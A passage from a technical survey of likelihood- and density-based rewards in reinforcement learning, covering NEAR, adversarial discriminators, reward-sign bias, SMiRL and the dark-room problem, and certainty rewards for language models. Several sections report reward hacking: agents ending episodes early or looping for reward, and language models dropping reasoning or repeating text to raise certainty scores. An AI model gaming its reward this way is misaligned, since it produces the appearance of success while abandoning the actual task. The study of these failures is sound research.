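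Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, use both extremes and many amounts of noise in between:

1. They turn motion-capture recordings into pairs of consecutive states, without the expert's actions.
2. They add noise at one of 50 levels, from a standard deviation of 20 down to 0.01. Each level has about 14% less noise than the one before.
3. They train an energy network on all the levels by denoising score matching, with the sign reversed so that higher values mean closer to the demonstrations. Then they freeze it.
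4. The agent starts with the reward for the noisiest level. When its average return has risen by a set percentage, it moves to the next level, with less noise. If its return falls by a set percentage, it moves back.

The switching is supposed to give the agent a broad reward at first and a more precise one later. But Diwan and colleagues define the reward at noise level $\sigma_k$ as

$$e(x, \sigma_k) = \frac{e(x)}{\sigma_k},$$

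where $e(x)$ is a single network that doesn't receive the noise level. A switch to the next level therefore multiplies the reward by about 1.17 and leaves the ranking of all motions unchanged. The broad coverage must come from training one network on every amount of noise. The change of scale can still affect learning, since the reward then goes through a function that flattens large values.

The experiments fit this reading. For walking and running, switching made no clear difference compared with a fixed noise level (a standard deviation of about 9.2). For a martial-arts balancing pose, the error was 0.94 with switching and 1.38 without, but the runs without switching varied a lot (a standard deviation of 0.8). When Diwan and colleagues added a task reward, the fixed level did slightly better, with an error of 1.23 against 1.33 for switching. They also report that the return often dropped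 after a switch at the low-noise end.

Score-Matching Motion Priors has no such switching. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) describes it as using a frozen diffusion model to score the agent's motion at a fixed set of noise levels. The paper's own method also keeps that model frozen but trains an adapter that adjusts it to the context.

NEAR has a failure similar to VIPER's motionless arm. The agent tends to learn poor behaviour when a movement is equally common in both directions in the data. The model takes only two neighbouring states as input, so it can rate rocking between two common poses as likely as finishing the movement. This could also explain the back-and-forth motion in Liu and colleagues' task.

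### A discriminator that keeps learning

A discriminator outputs $D(x)$, its estimate of the probability that $x$ came from the demonstrations. If it sees equal amounts of both kinds of data, the best possible discriminator is

$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{expert}}(x)}{p_{\text{expert}}(x) + p_{\text{agent}}(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)} = \ln p_{\text{expert}}(x) - \ln p_{\text{agent}}(x).$$

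Jaegle and colleagues use two density models to compute the reward shown on the right. When the agent does something too often, that behaviour becomes easier to recognise as the agent's, and the reward for it falls.

This matters most when a density model favours the wrong thing. Suppose that 0.1% of demonstrated motion is a certain twitch, but a density model gives the twitch a probability of 20%, more than any other single motion. With perfect training, the agent's behaviour depends on the design of the reward:

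| Reward | How often the agent twitches |
|---|---|
| Log-probability under the frozen model | Always |
| The same, minus the log-probability under a model of the agent's own motion | 20% of the time |
| Log-odds from a discriminator that keeps learning | 0.1% of the time |

If a frozen model alone supplies the reward and wrongly assigns high likelihood to a twitch, the agent gets the same reward for twitching on the millionth attempt as on the first. Adding a second model that tracks the agent's behavior keeps the twitch from dominating, but the agent still copies the frozen model's error. A discriminator can correct the error because it keeps comparing the agent's behavior with the original demonstrations.

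Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusing States and Matching Scores*, use a design like the one in the middle row. They freeze a diffusion model of the expert's states and, in every round, fit another to the states from all the agent's earlier policies. The agent gets more reward where the expert model removes noise better than the agent model does. On five of six control tasks, the method matched the expert's performance and outperformed every competing method.

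Retraining the discriminator makes the reward unstable. Diwan and colleagues tested this on AMP by freezing a walking agent while the discriminator kept learning. The rewards for the same behaviour varied widely, though less so later in training. In another test, they retrained the discriminator against a fixed agent, and it reached 100% accuracy within 75 updates. Its output for the agent's motion then fell to almost zero, so better and worse attempts earned nearly the same reward. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a discriminator-based agent learned to run faster than their own agent at first but began to oscillate heavily after two million steps.

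DiffAIL and DIFO replace the classifier with a diffusion model, but both remain adversarial methods, as Wu and colleagues point out. DiffAIL builds its discriminator from a diffusion model's denoising error, and DIFO uses a diffusion model to distinguish the expert's state transitions from the agent's. When Wu and colleagues ran DiffAIL, its network weights grew without limit at the start of training on all four humanoid tasks they tried. They have a competing method and tested only one implementation, so the result doesn't show that the approach always fails.

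### Does a frozen reward produce better motion?

Diwan and colleagues trained humanoids on six kinds of motion, with five runs for each method. Pose error is the average distance in metres between the agent's body parts and the expert's once the two motions are aligned in time. Speed is how fast the body's central part moves, in metres per second.

| Motion (number of clips) | Pose error: NEAR | Pose error: AMP | Speed: NEAR | Speed: AMP | Speed: expert |
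|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking (74) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.25 | 1.87 | 1.31 |
| Running (26) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 3.52 | 3.79 | 3.55 |
| Left punch (19) | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Balancing pose (3) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Mummy-style walk (1) | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Spin kick (1) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.05 |

NEAR matched the experts' speed well when it had many clips but did worse than AMP when it had only one. Diwan and colleagues suggest that one clip is too little data to fit a distribution, whereas AMP's discriminator only has to classify. The speed of the mummy-style walk averaged 0.33 across runs with a standard deviation of 0.40, so some of these agents probably hardly moved.

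AMP's pose error varied less between runs than with the frozen reward on five of the six motions, so the table doesn't support the idea that freezing the reward makes the final result more reliable. Diwan and colleagues say nobody knows why adversarial methods work about as well as the alternatives despite the faults in their rewards. One possibility they mention is that the discriminator's inputs keep changing, which may stop it from becoming perfect.

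NEAR did have an advantage over AMP when the agents also had to reach a target, with an average task return of 2.75 against 2.23 for walking and 1.74 against −0.15 for running. When they had to reach the target and punch it, AMP was slightly ahead, at 3.85 against 3.6.

### Why the sign of the reward matters

When an episode ends, the agent stops collecting reward, which amounts to a reward of zero for every remaining step. If the reward per step is negative, the agent can therefore get a higher total by ending the episode early. A humanoid that walks like the experts for 1,000 steps, at −2 nats per step, gets −2,000. If it throws itself to the ground and the episode ends after 20 steps, it gets −200 even at −10 nats per step. The reward favours falling over, although every step of the fall is far less likely under the model than a step of good walking.

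Positive rewards have the opposite effect. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, show this with a task that has a start, a midpoint and a goal. The expert goes straight to the goal in two steps. An agent instead goes from the midpoint back to the start once, so it takes four steps. The agent makes the first move twice, which is half of its steps and also half of the expert's, so a perfect discriminator gives that move $D = 0.5$. It gives the final move $D = 2/3$ and the move backwards $D = 0$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total rewards are:

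| Reward at each step | Direct route | Route with one loop |
|---|---|---|
| $-\ln(1-D)$, never negative | 1.78 | 2.44 |
| $\ln D$, never positive | −1.09 | $-\infty$ |
| $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$, either sign | 0.69 | $-\infty$ |

With the positive reward, the agent earns 37% more by looping than by following the expert's route. The discriminator classifies the backward move perfectly, but the lowest reward it can assign is zero, and the agent then receives the reward for the first move again.

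In a task where the agent should stay alive as long as possible, the never-positive reward fails instead. The reward that can take either sign only partly solves the problem. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy motion, so most rewards are negative, and agents often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

This bias can also make a bad reward look good. If a task only requires an agent to stay upright, any positive reward will encourage that, even if the discriminator has learned nothing about the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that success on such tasks is therefore hard to attribute to the learned reward.

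The sign of the reward from a frozen density model can depend on the units. If a joint angle follows a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, its highest log-density is 1.38. In degrees, the same distribution has a highest log-density of −2.66. Switching from radians to degrees could therefore make an agent end its episodes early instead of prolonging them. Energy models have the same problem because they leave out the constant $\ln Z$. Liu and colleagues choose a linear function of the energy for each environment, and in tasks where the agent can end the episode, the constant in that function can change whether the agent prolongs the episode or ends it early.

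Kostrikov and colleagues address this by treating the end of an episode as a state in which the agent stays forever, and letting the discriminator learn a reward for that state. If the experts never fall over, ending an episode by falling should get a low reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of −1 per step in this final state adds −99 to the return, which can easily outweigh what the agent gains by falling. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that existing rewards also fail when a task can end in several different ways, and proposes a new one for such tasks.

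Every episode in Wu and colleagues' experiments lasts exactly 1,000 steps, so the agent can't gain by ending it early or late. NEAR subtracts the agent's recent average reward, which keeps the reward near zero and should weaken the incentive to shorten or prolong episodes.

### A model that is most confident where it has no data

Some density models cover only the expert's actions, given the state. Many systems fit such a model to demonstrations and use it in a KL penalty while the agent learns from a separate task reward. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found a serious fault in the usual version, where a neural network predicts the mean $\mu(s)$ and variance $\sigma^2(s)$ of a Gaussian distribution over actions. In a door-opening task with a simulated hand, the predicted variance was small near the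 demonstrations and almost zero everywhere else, so the model was most certain in the states it had never seen, where it should have been least certain.

Training by likelihood doesn't prevent this because it checks the variance only on the demonstrations. The consequences follow from the Gaussian formula:

$$\ln \pi_0(a \mid s) = -\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \ln\sigma - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\pi, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial a}\ln \pi_0(a \mid s) = -\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

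As the variance goes to zero, both the penalty for deviating from the mean and its gradient go to infinity. For an action that differs from the mean by 0.5, the numbers are:

| Variance | Squared-error term | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 0.005 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 125 | 500 |

Far from the data, the agent is therefore under enormous pressure to copy an action that is little more than a guess.

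To check that the variance was the cause, Rudner and colleagues used fixed mean actions that achieved 60% of the best possible performance and set the variance to each of the three values in the table. Lower variances led to larger penalties and gradients, unstable training and lower returns. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

In a second test, on the door task, every model had the same mean actions, which alone opened the door about 80% of the time. When the variances came from neural networks, including groups of networks, the agents' success rate never exceeded 20% and eventually fell. When the variance increased with distance from the data, the success rate reached nearly 100%. Since the means were identical, the difference must come from the variance.

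The better variance came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that compares each new state with the demonstrated ones and becomes less certain as the similarity decreases. The agent stays close to the expert near the demonstrations, and the penalty elsewhere is weak enough for it to explore. With this model, agents opened the door 90% of the time after 100,000 steps, a quarter of the steps the best earlier method needed. The model requires more computation, and on a running task with 15,000 data points, each round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12.

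Setting a minimum variance did not help. The neural networks in the door test already had a minimum of about 0.01. This keeps the numbers finite, but the networks still pull the agent towards bad guesses as strongly as towards good advice.

With a pure likelihood reward, variance collapse would instead encourage the agent to leave the demonstrated states for ones the model has never seen, where the variance collapses. An agent that always takes the model's mean action earns 1.38 nats per step where the model's standard deviation is 0.1, but 3.69 where it is 0.01. A full KL penalty doesn't create this incentive, because it is zero wherever the agent's distribution matches the model's, whatever the variance.

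### Recovering rewards from diffusion policies

Many robots now learn by imitation with a diffusion policy, in which a diffusion model generates the actions. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, show how to obtain a reward from this kind of model. They assume that experts usually choose good actions but sometimes choose worse ones, with a probability that depends on how much worse. If $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of action $a$ in state $s$, $V(s)$ the value of the state, and $\alpha$ a measure of the expert's randomness, then

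$$\ln \pi_{\text{expert}}(a \mid s) = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\alpha}.$$

A model that learns the slope of this log-density with respect to the action also learns the slope of $Q$. Ji and colleagues' system, EnergyFlow, learns an energy whose slope removes the noise, so the same network generates actions and scores them. But the slope determines $Q$ only up to a constant that can differ between states, so the energy can rank actions within a state but can't be used to compare states.

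Using the raw energy as a reward ignores this limit. Ji and colleagues trained agents on two robot-arm tasks, and the agents rewarded with the raw energy soon stopped improving. They explain that maximising likelihood can encourage an agent to stay in common states instead of making progress. They addressed this by subtracting the average score of 16 random actions in the same state. Agents trained with this centred reward achieved almost the same success as those with a hand-designed one, and adding a reward for completing the task worked best.

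Centring may remove one preference between states but introduce another. If the expert's action scores 5 in one state and random actions average 3, the centred reward is 5 − 3 = 2. In a state where the scores are 1 and −3, it is 1 − (−3) = 4. The agent then earns more in states where random actions score far below the expert's action, such as when it is holding a part just above a narrow slot. The reward for completing the task gives the agent a reason to release the part instead of continuing to hold it there.

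Ji and colleagues also compared methods on five manipulation tasks. An ordinary diffusion policy, which copies the expert's actions, succeeded 91.2% of the time. EnergyFlow used as a policy reached 93.8%, NEAR 66.5%, and Liu and colleagues' energy method 61.7%. The last two are competitors' methods and may not have had the best settings. Still, when the expert's actions are available, a designer should have a good reason to turn them into a reward instead of copying them.

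### How varied is the learned motion?

There is little evidence on this. Liu and colleagues trained an agent to move along a line, with an expert whose steps varied randomly around 0.25 in the first half and 0.75 in the second. The agent's average steps were very close to the expert's, but its steps varied less. Liu and colleagues consider this good, since the best policy is usually deterministic. The formula $p^{1/\beta}$ also predicts less variation when the entropy weight $\beta$ is below 1. Their reward, a linear function of the energy, can unintentionally lower that weight, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the weight on entropy.

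The pose error measure in the NEAR experiments can't detect a loss of variety, because it compares each of the agent's motions with every clip in the dataset and averages the results. An agent that reproduced all 74 walking clips perfectly would score worse than one that always copied the clip most similar, on average, to the others. The two would tie only if every clip were equally similar, on average, to the rest.

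## What happens when an agent is rewarded for its own predictability?

The agents in the last two sections all had something to imitate, but a likelihood reward can also come from a model that learns only from the agent's own behaviour. The agent then gets more reward by becoming easier to predict. In some simulated worlds, agents learn to play Tetris or keep their balance from this reward alone. Language models given such rewards often improve at first, but with longer training many end up writing very little or repeating themselves.

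### Rewarding familiar states

Much of the research on agents without a task reward has encouraged novelty. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, did the opposite. They fit a density model to the states the agent has seen since the current episode began, and the reward for each new state is its log-probability under that model:

$$r_t = \ln p_{t-1}(s_t).$$

They then add the new state to the data, refit the model and repeat. The model can be very simple, such as a separate distribution for each variable. The policy also receives the model's parameters, so the agent can learn to accept an unfamiliar state now if it leads to many familiar ones later.

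The density model tracks the agent's own distribution $q$, so the KL divergence between them stays small. By the KL identity, the average reward is then about $-H(q)$, and the agent maximizes it by making its states as alike as possible. SMiRL adds the log-probability under a model of the agent's own observations to the reward, whereas Jaegle and colleagues' imitation reward subtracts it.

Suppose a thermostat gets this reward in a house whose unheated temperature has a standard deviation of 10 degrees. If the density model is a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average reward is about $-\ln\sigma - 1.42$. Leaving the heater off earns −3.72 per step, and reducing the standard deviation to 1 degree earns −1.42. The thermostat learns to control the temperature without being given a target. But holding the house at 90°F earns as much as holding it at 70°F, and in a perfectly insulated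 house, where the temperature never changes, doing nothing earns the maximum.

### From Tetris to the edge of a cliff

Berseth and colleagues chose environments where things go wrong unless the agent acts. In Tetris, blocks keep arriving and fill the board. After 3,000 epochs of training, the SMiRL agent played without dying, matching an agent trained with a penalty for each death. This makes sense because nearly empty boards vary much less than boards full of random blocks.

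In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, to jump forward on a treadmill that was carrying it backwards, and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it. By contrast, agents with novelty bonuses got worse at the games over time, and humanoids with those bonuses jumped off the cliff and the pedestal because there are many different ways to fall.

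The Tetris results are measured in deaths per episode, so an episode apparently continues after a death. If a death ended the episode, negative rewards might have taught the agent to lose quickly.

SMiRL sometimes needed a novelty bonus to find the most predictable behaviour. On the treadmill, the humanoid walked well only after Berseth and colleagues added one. In a maze called HauntedHouse, enemies chase the agent, and the doors leading to a safe room are in different places each episode. With SMiRL alone, the agent did not explore enough to reach the room. With a bonus for rarely visited states, it learned to search for the doors, which meant more surprise at first but much less later. The two rewards don't cancel out because the bonus depends on how novel a state is compared with everything seen in training, while SMiRL's reward depends on how familiar it is within the current episode.

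A SMiRL agent can also imitate examples. Berseth and colleagues added pictures of a desired Tetris board to the density model's data before the episode started, and the agent built the same box or checkerboard pattern. Adding eight recorded walks to the data helped a humanoid that was also rewarded for walking learn faster and fall less.

### Why the world has to be unstable

In a quiet world, an agent can be predictable without doing anything useful. Berseth and colleagues measured how quiet a world is by comparing the entropy of the states visited by three agents: one that acted at random, one with a novelty bonus (RND) and one with SMiRL. The table shows how the other two agents' entropy differed from the random agent's in some of the games.

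| Game | Novelty bonus | SMiRL | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, DefendTheLine | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom, TakeCover | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Space Invaders | 1.9 | −10.2 | −8.3 |
| River Raid | −5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

A negative sum indicates an unstable world, where random play produces about as much entropy as deliberate novelty-seeking and an agent has to work to reduce it. In Berzerk, SMiRL could hardly reduce entropy below the level of random play, so the agent had little to learn from the reward. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do badly on most Atari games for this reason.

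The sum is a crude measure. SMiRL removed more entropy in Gravitar than in Tetris, but Gravitar counts as stable because the novelty bonus added more than SMiRL removed. In River Raid, the SMiRL agent's states were more varied than the random agent's, so it failed even at its own objective.

An unstable environment is also not enough to make the reward useful. In Tetris and Doom, the events that make the world unpredictable are the ones a designer wants the agent to avoid. In a shop, customers are the main source of unpredictability, so a SMiRL agent that controlled the door would have a reason to lock it, even though the owner wants customers to come in.

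### The dark room

Biologists and philosophers have debated a similar problem for years. According to neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, a theory of brain function, living things act to minimise surprise, meaning the negative log-probability of what they sense. The obvious objection is that animals should then find a dark room and stay there.

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Thornton, Friston and Clark, 2012) is written as a conversation, in which Thornton presents a dilemma. If surprise depends only on how often each raw sensation occurs, the free-energy theory predicts that animals will stay in the dark. The theory can avoid this prediction if theorists can give an animal any expectations they like, but it then risks becoming true by definition.

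Friston replies that surprise always depends on the agent's model. An animal that evolved to expect rich surroundings finds a dark room surprising and leaves, though some cave animals do live in the dark. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) dismisses the problem as a misunderstanding of what "surprise" means.

The KL identity splits average surprise under a model $p$ into two terms, $H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \Vert p)$. A dark room reduces the first term to zero but may increase the second. With SMiRL, the model adapts to wherever the agent stays, so the second term soon shrinks and the dark-room objection applies in full. Friston's reply applies when the reward comes from a model trained in advance, such as VIPER's model of expert videos.

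A likelihood reward favors the desired behavior only if the model gives that behavior a high enough probability. Suppose a model scores each moment separately, giving darkness a probability of 1% and dividing the other 99% equally among 1,000 lit scenes. Darkness scores −4.6 nats and each lit scene −6.9, so the agent gets more reward by staying in the dark permanently. A model with a longer memory than the four frames of VIPER's robot-arm model could solve this by predicting that the agent will leave the dark.

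The debate resumed in 2020, when Sun and Firestone argued that Friston's answer is trivial, since it amounts to saying that agents avoid dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay in them. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* (2020) that useful predictions are optimistic. During a famine, an animal's model keeps predicting enough blood sugar, and the mismatch makes the animal look for food. They argue that the theory makes testable predictions once someone has specified the organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but a designer still has to supply the agent's goals, now as part of its initial expectations.

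*Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) argues instead that an agent minimising prediction error over the long term will act curiously, and that this leads it out of dark rooms. The HauntedHouse agent did search the maze for the sake of later predictability, but its search ended in the quietest room.

In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021), long-term planning led an agent to retreat from surprise more thoroughly. Two policies took turns controlling the agent, one seeking surprise and the other avoiding it. The agent started in a noisy room with an open door to a dark one. The surprise-avoiding policy first learned to go to the dark room, as a SMiRL agent can. The surprise-seeking policy responded by taking the agent as far from the door as possible during its turns. The surprise-avoiding policy then learned to shut the door with the agent inside the dark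 room.

### Four ways to reward a language model for certainty

A language model that answers a question without using tools observes only its own text, so its world is very stable. Berseth and colleagues' reasoning suggests that it will find easy ways to be predictable. Which ones it finds depends on the reward formula.

Let $y$ be a response of $T$ tokens to a question, $p_t$ the model's distribution for token $t$ given the question and the text so far, and $U$ the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

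| Certainty reward | Formula | Easy way to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | Write less |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \ln p_t(y_t)$ | Leave out uncertain tokens, or add predictable ones |
| Negative token entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ | The same |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(U \Vert p_t)$ | Write text that rules out most of the vocabulary |

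A **sequence probability** is a product of numbers below one, so it shrinks with every token. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response gets a reward of $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ and a 100-token response gets $0.9^{100} \approx 0.00003$. The longer response would need a probability of about 0.99 for every token to match the shorter one.

Averaging removes this automatic penalty on length but allows two other shortcuts. Suppose a response contains 100 tokens of reasoning, averaging −0.5 nats per token, and a 20-token answer, averaging −0.05. The model could raise its overall average by dropping the reasoning or by adding 900 tokens of repetition, which average −0.01 because repeated text is highly predictable.

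| Response | Average log-probability | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | −0.43 | $7 \times 10^{-23}$ |
| Answer only | −0.05 | 0.37 |
| Reasoning, answer and repetition | −0.06 | $9 \times 10^{-27}$ |

Both shortcuts raise the average by almost the same amount, so the formula doesn't determine whether responses will become shorter or longer. Negative token entropy allows the same two shortcuts.

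**Self-certainty** is less intuitive. Writing out the divergence for a vocabulary of size $|V|$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(U \Vert p_t) = -\ln|V| - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v}\ln p_t(v).$$

Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it depends mostly on tokens the model would almost never write. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. If one token is nearly certain and each of the others has a probability of $10^{-10}$, self-certainty is 11.5. If two tokens each have a probability of about one half and each of the others has a probability of $10^{-12}$, self-certainty is higher, at 16.1. The reward can therefore allow several tokens to remain likely, while token entropy penalises this. Self-certainty also has no upper limit, whereas the two other averages can't exceed zero.

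Yang and colleagues write that certainty rewards depend on a statistical relationship between confidence and correctness, and that neither log-probability nor entropy is itself a probability of being correct.

### Training sharpens what the model already prefers

When the scoring model is the agent itself, the reward changes as the agent learns. Suppose an agent's policy starts as the weighted coin, with a 0.6 probability of heads. In each round, the reward for an outcome is its log-probability under the policy from the start of that round, and a KL penalty of weight 1 keeps the agent close to that same policy. Each round squares the odds of heads, so the probability of heads goes from 0.60 to 0.69, 0.84, 0.96 and 0.998. If the original coin model had stayed fixed as both reward and reference, the probability would have stopped at 0.69.

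*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* proves a theorem of this kind for a related reward called majority voting. The model answers the same question several times, and each response receives a reward of 1 if it gives the most common answer and 0 otherwise. In each round, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies the odds of that answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, five such rounds raise its probability from 40% to 99%. Under the theorem, the probability converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every update makes at least a minimum amount of progress. This result depends heavily on the second assumption, but the researchers tested both assumptions on four mathematics problems, taking 1,024 samples at each step. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to above 98% on all four problems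 after 50 steps.

The theorem applies whether the majority answer is right or wrong. Different responses that lead to the majority answer keep their relative probabilities, so some variety remains. Very short or repetitive responses therefore need another explanation, such as the shortcuts above. For certainty rewards, the paper only sketches a proof, which covers rewards that rise with the probability of the response but not self-certainty.

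To see how sharpening affects answers to individual problems, the researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, on each of 25 mathematics problems, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident but did not change whether its preferred answer was correct. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

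Sharpening can still help on other problems where the model already leans towards the right answer. In another test, the researchers trained the model separately on six problems where the highest-reward response was usually wrong. This corrected its answers to two problems outside the training data.

### Rise, fall and two kinds of collapse

In longer training on about 17,000 mathematics problems, training on majority votes at first matched or beat training on the correct answers. Later, accuracy on competition problems fell while the reward kept rising. The researchers tried five self-generated rewards and varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples. Nearly every run eventually got worse, and even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

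The failures mostly matched the reward formulas. Sequence probability led to very short responses, while average log-probability and token entropy led to repetition. With self-certainty and majority voting, performance declined more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data. The researchers say this is because self-certainty is less aggressive than maximising probability directly, and majority voting scores only the final answer, so the model gains nothing from predictable wording.

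Majority voting collapsed sooner with more samples per problem. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for the whole pass. If the problem were a noisy estimate of the majority, we would expect more samples to delay the collapse. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.005 delayed it by only about 40 steps.

The starting model mattered more than these settings. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, but a version already trained on example responses improved before it collapsed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on the reasoning of a much larger one, did not collapse in this comparison. The paper describes collapse as inevitable, which is too strong for that run.

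The researchers propose using the time until collapse to choose models for further training. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from training on correct answers, and measuring the time until collapse took 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. The researchers define collapse as the point where the rewards match the true ones less than 1% of the time, so identifying it requires the correct answers, although they say the test needs none.

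### What happened on programming problems

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* tests the same DeepSeek model on 6,753 programming problems. One control run was rewarded for passing test cases. The other runs used average log-probability, token entropy, self-certainty, or the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens as the reward. The table shows how the runs had changed by step 100. Trajectory entropy measures how unpredictable the responses are to the model itself.

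| Measure | Early in training | Certainty rewards, step 100 | Control, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Trajectory entropy | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6–36.2 | 24.5 |
| Reasoning-related tokens | 12.5 | 4.2–5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

The control shows that reinforcement learning alone doesn't cause the collapse. All four certainty rewards were averages, and this length normalisation did not prevent short responses. It was probably easier to raise the average by leaving out uncertain reasoning than by improving that reasoning.

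With other settings, the same rewards produced responses near the maximum length. The study's appendix reports that, with 16 samples per problem, every method except self-certainty ended at about 8,000 tokens, out of a limit of 8,192, with almost no entropy. With eight or 12 samples, those methods ended at 950 to 1,400 tokens. The main experiments also used 16 samples, and the study doesn't explain why their results differ from the appendix's. The appendix follows these runs to between steps 150 and 170, so the responses may have shrunk by step 100 and grown again later. Either way, the same reward can produce both kinds of collapse, as the arithmetic of averages suggests.

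Certainty also became less informative about correctness as the model learned to maximise it. After training, the model was more confident in both its correct and incorrect programs, and the gap in confidence between them narrowed. The control model had a wider gap. But rewarding correctness doesn't always preserve this gap. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) used a correctness reward and tracked entropy at critical tokens, the points where a response could go in different directions. Entropy started at about 1.6 for both right and wrong responses but fell further for the wrong ones, so the model ended up more confident in its wrong responses than in its right ones.

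### When certainty rewards are useful

Short training runs can work well. In the programming experiments, the run with the token-entropy reward used no test cases, yet it reached 16.6% accuracy on LiveCodeBench at step 30, higher than the control's 15.4% at step 100. Part of the gain may come from shorter responses, because responses averaging 7,300 tokens must often have hit the 8,192-token limit unfinished. When the researchers doubled the limit for evaluation at step 80, the control scored 17.9%, compared with 14.7% for the best certainty reward.

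A short run with self-certainty as the reward can also replace the first part of training with test cases. After 50 steps with self-certainty and 40 with test cases, the model reached 15.1%, almost the same as with test cases throughout. After 105 steps with self-certainty, the same 40 steps brought it to only 12.0%. The damage was less lasting with token entropy, where a model trained for 105 steps recovered to 14.8%.

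The strongest result in favour of certainty rewards comes from a larger model, Qwen3-4B. Trained with self-certainty, it scored 41.5% on one version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 34.6% when trained with test cases, and the lead lasted until the run ended at step 105. On a newer version, the two methods were almost equal, at 26.3% and 26.5%. The researchers did not test random rewards on this model, but on the DeepSeek model random rewards scored 15.2% and the best certainty reward 14.5%. Some of the benefit of certainty rewards may therefore have little to do with certainty.

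Small datasets are another promising case. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* compares majority voting on datasets of different sizes, using 600 training steps for each. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The model trained on 32 problems also stayed closer to the original, with about half the KL divergence of the one trained on 512. The researchers suggest that it memorised a few answers without changing its general behaviour. Even when they chose 32 problems where the majority answer was almost always wrong, the model improved on other competition problems.

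This makes majority voting attractive for test-time training, where a model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the answers. On 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and then levelled off without collapsing. Certainty rewards were less reliable in the programming study. When the DeepSeek model trained on the 279 problems of its own benchmark, responses stayed long until about step 70 and then collapsed. Accuracy fell from 16% to 10% with self-certainty and stayed near 14% with token entropy. Majority voting and certainty rewards were tested on different subjects and different numbers of problems, so the difference in their results could be due to any of these factors or to the reward itself.

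Certainty can also supplement a reward for correct answers. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Know When to Explore*, call training on certainty alone "inherently conservative" because it struggles with problems that need reasoning outside the model's most confident paths. Their method penalises certainty on problems the model fails more than 40% of the time, which encourages it to try something else, and rewards certainty on problems it fails less often. (Their printed formula for certainty has the wrong sign.) Compared with a reward for correctness alone, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition by 2.9 percentage points for 2024 and 1.3 points for 2025. It also worked better than always rewarding certainty or always penalising it.

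## What happens when a language model is rewarded for making a known answer likely?

With a reference-answer reward, the model writes its reasoning and is then scored on how probable that reasoning makes a known good answer. A model rewarded for certainty can raise its reward by writing any text it can easily predict, but a reference-answer reward prevents this because it scores text the model did not choose. This works about as well as rewarding correct answers when the answers are short, but when they were long, models in the most thorough comparison so far almost stopped reasoning.

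### Scoring an answer that the model did not write

Training on a question $q$ takes four steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning $z$ and stops where its answer would begin.
2. The training program adds the reference answer $a^*$ from the dataset.
3. The model reads the whole text once and computes the probability of each token of $a^*$.
4. These probabilities determine the reward for the reasoning.

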